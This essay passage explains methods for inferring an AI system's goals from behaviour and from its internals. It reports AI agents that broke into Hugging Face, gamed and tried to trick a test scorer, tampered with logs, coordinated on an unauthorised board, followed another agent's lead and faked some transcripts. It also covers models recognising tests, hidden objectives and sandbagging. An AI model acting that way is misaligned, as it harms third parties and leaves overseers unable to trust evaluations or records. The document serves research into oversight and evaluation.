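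Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which goals are likely, and that we can't learn these from observation alone. A common one is that agents are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the anti-rational robot, but it also leads us to misread anyone who repeatedly makes the same mistake. For example, a smoker who has failed to quit ten times would seem to want to smoke. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

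We also know that an AI system's training rewards good performance, and it is hard to see why that would produce a system that wants to fail and is reliably bad at failing. This is a good reason to reject the anti-rational explanation in practice. It is a much weaker reason to reject the explanation without a goal, since training can produce a collection of rules, and it doesn't help us distinguish between two goals that earned the same reward in training.

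### Two models of the same patients

Now suppose we do know the goal, and the agent always takes the action it expects to serve that goal best. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well we could then predict its choices in a new environment. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it.

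Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. Types 1 and 4 naturally have a blood pressure of "1", and the others have "0". The AI is then put to work on patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Two world models give the following results, where 1 is a good outcome and 0 a bad one:

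| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | A, without | B, without | A, with drug (model 1) | B, with drug (model 1) | A, with drug (model 2) | B, with drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

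Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions, so an AI with either model chooses B. With the drug, an AI with the first model still chooses B, but an AI with the second chooses A. The models' predictions differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has ever seen these patients with a blood pressure of 1.

We can still set limits on what the AI believes. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. B succeeds with both types and A with only one, which puts B ahead by one fifth of all patients. The other three fifths could all favour A or all favour B, so the AI must believe that B's advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points. This is narrower than the full range from −100 to +100, but it includes zero, so we can't rule out either choice.

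The conclusion would be different if the drug affected fewer people. Suppose 80% of patients naturally had a blood pressure of 1, and that among them B always worked and A worked half the time. Those patients alone would put B ahead by 40 percentage points overall, and the remaining 20% could change this by at most 20 points, so the AI would have to prefer B. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind, which holds exactly when the evidence rules out at least one decision. Observations from several environments can tighten the limits. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the evidence can't rule out any decision.

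The limits get wider if we relax the assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to about −55 points. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the one its developers measure. If it counts at least 90% of the measured good outcomes as good, the lower limit is −64 points. If we know nothing about how the two notions are related, the lower limit returns to −100.

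Some questions about an AI's intentions cannot be answered from its behaviour, even under the original assumptions. One definition of fairness requires that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues show that an AI's behaviour is always compatible both with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense and with it believing they are far from fair.

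These results assume a known goal and a rational agent, so they are less pessimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann's. They also complement the theorems about recovering a world model from behaviour, because here we have watched the agent in only one setting.

### Measuring agency from the outside

Dennett says we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does, so he doesn't need to settle what is inside it. The stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature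 near the setting" are about equally simple.

A lookup table can easily be an agent by Dennett's standard. If a table plays chess very well, we will predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by trying to read its rows. Dennett is therefore asking which description is useful to an observer, and the answer can depend on what the observer knows.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which we describe directly by its outputs for each input, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which we describe by the goal it pursues. They give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half, calculate how likely the observed behaviour is under each, and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

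The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. There are 24 combinations of these, so a device is in effect a lookup table with 24 rows. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors.

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one.
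- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 900 to one.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36, the calculation still strongly favoured an agent, because few other explanations would get it there at all.
- When it moved at random for 100 steps, both hypotheses predicted badly, and a device came out ahead with a probability of 92%.

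In one of their examples, a triangle set out towards one balloon and then turned back for another. The calculation classified it as a device until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals, so the result depends on which agents and devices we include. A triangle that headed for an unmarked corner would match none of the goals on the list.

A lookup table of an agent's moves would get the same score as the agent, because the score depends only on the moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this. They point out that the AlphaGo network that suggests moves plays well without any search, and that "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a long list of weights. If the devices include every possible program, they also include programs that pursue goals, which makes the contrast between agents and devices much weaker. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time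 to run.

A more recent measure compares goals with chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in three steps:

1. Choose a goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each possible level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of imaginary agents, from hopeless to perfect, with no habits beyond what the goal requires.
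3. Find the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system's choices, and measure how much better it predicts them than pure chance does.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. On average, the natural logarithm of the probability this agent gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For an agent that chooses at random, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of zero.

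A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. The sign would then show whether the mouse reaches the cheese or avoids it, but we still couldn't use the score to distinguish a rational mouse from an anti-rational one with the opposite goal.

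MEG depends only on the policy and the environment, so a table of the mouse's moves scores exactly as highly as the mouse. Simple mechanisms can also score highly. A reliable thermostat's behaviour is far from random, so we should expect it to get a high score for keeping the temperature near its setting. Orseau and colleagues' method would leave the thermostat on the borderline, because it compares the goal's predictions with those of a mechanical rule, whereas MEG compares them with chance.

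The score also depends on what we measure. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. We would have to choose some effect of the text, such as whether a program runs or a reader changes their mind. If we overlook the outcome that the model brings about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change when the model is in different situations. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that certain variables provide, which is a sensible way to regard all of these methods.

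### When a system recognises a test

All these methods work less well if a system can tell that it is being observed. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported evidence that language models can recognise tests. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it might have behaved the same way anyway.

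Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model has a harmful goal and misbehaves half the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. If it never recognises tests, its chance of passing twenty is about one in a million. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 5% of all tests, and its chance of passing all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If we initially thought the model was equally likely to be harmful or harmless, twenty clean results would then lower the probability that it is harmful only to about 26%. If it recognised every test, that probability would stay at 50%.

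This calculation treats the tests as independent, but they may share features that identify them as tests. In that case, additional tests of the same kind provide even less evidence. Testers could learn more by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or by examining the model's behaviour during ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. People wanted to know why the agents had done it, which made their goals a practical question.

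OpenAI let outside investigators look for an answer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

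The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title as the report, says that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. It would be hard to explain why they worked so long on the scorer if they had only wanted the answers. This sustained effort also fits poorly with the March 2026 post's description of models that merely take whatever opportunity is available.

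But understanding the scorer was probably a means to something else. The agents might have wanted to get a high score, finish their assigned task, or do whatever the other agents were doing. Levine notes that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. An agent that follows another agent's suggestion has a different motive from the agent that made it, even if both take the same actions.

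The agents also didn't all act the same way. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, one agent decided not to participate because it thought another agent's actions were malicious. We therefore can't attribute a single motive to all 1,200 agents, even if they were copies of the same model.

Much of the evidence came from what the agents wrote while they reasoned. A written plan may mention an aim before any action reveals it. If an agent writes that it needs to know how the scorer checks its answers, and then looks for the scorer's code, the text and the actions support each other. The text alone is weaker evidence. A language model can write "I want a high score" because that is a likely thing for such a character to write, and we have already seen a model describe the school method of addition after adding in another way. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts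 the investigators examined were faked, so they couldn't assume the written record was genuine.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances. A record of what happened is not enough to answer the second question. Investigators would have to restart agents from saved points and change their situation. For example, they could tell an agent that the scorer had accepted its answer. If the agent then stopped investigating the scorer, that would suggest it had wanted the score. If it carried on, it might have been curious about the scorer, or it might not have believed the investigators.

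How much outsiders can learn depends on what the company lets them see. METR says that OpenAI removed no information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

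### What access to the inside adds

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the same action could serve opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win his money, or she may want to charm him by letting him win a large pot.

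Suppose Alice calls, and we can read the program that controls her. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above 50%. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is *below* 50%. Both programs can produce the same call, but the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. Reading the program can therefore show which goal it has when the call alone doesn't.

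However, this works only if we know what the parts of the program mean. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else. In a trained network the variables don't have names, so researchers have to work out what each internal value represents. As the XOR experiments showed, several readings may fit. Even if a value clearly represents Bob's victory, that victory might be Alice's goal, something she wants to avoid, or just something she predicts.

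Evidence from inside a network could still correct some faults of behavioural measures. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that by working out a network's algorithm, researchers might discover which outcomes it pursues without guessing them in advance. The answer might also hold up better after a distribution shift. MacDermott and colleagues considered such methods immature in 2024. As an intermediate step, they propose applying MEG to goals defined over a network's internal values.

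To test a method for finding a model's goals, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Anthropic created such a model for a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which separate teams with different kinds of access searched it for a hidden objective. This design lets researchers check the teams' answers and compare how much each kind of access helps. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses a similar setup to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

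A goal researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. The people searching know there is probably something to find, and the planted goal is likely to be one that people can state in a sentence. A model trained on many tasks might have several goals that apply in different situations, or a mixture of heuristics that no single goal describes well. A team that searched such a model and found nothing wouldn't know whether its methods had failed or the model had no hidden goal.

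Written reasoning, which was very useful in the Hugging Face investigation, may also be getting scarcer. Levine warns that newer models are increasingly able to reason without it. Investigators would then have to get the same information from the network's internal computation, and nobody can yet read a plan there as easily as in a transcript.
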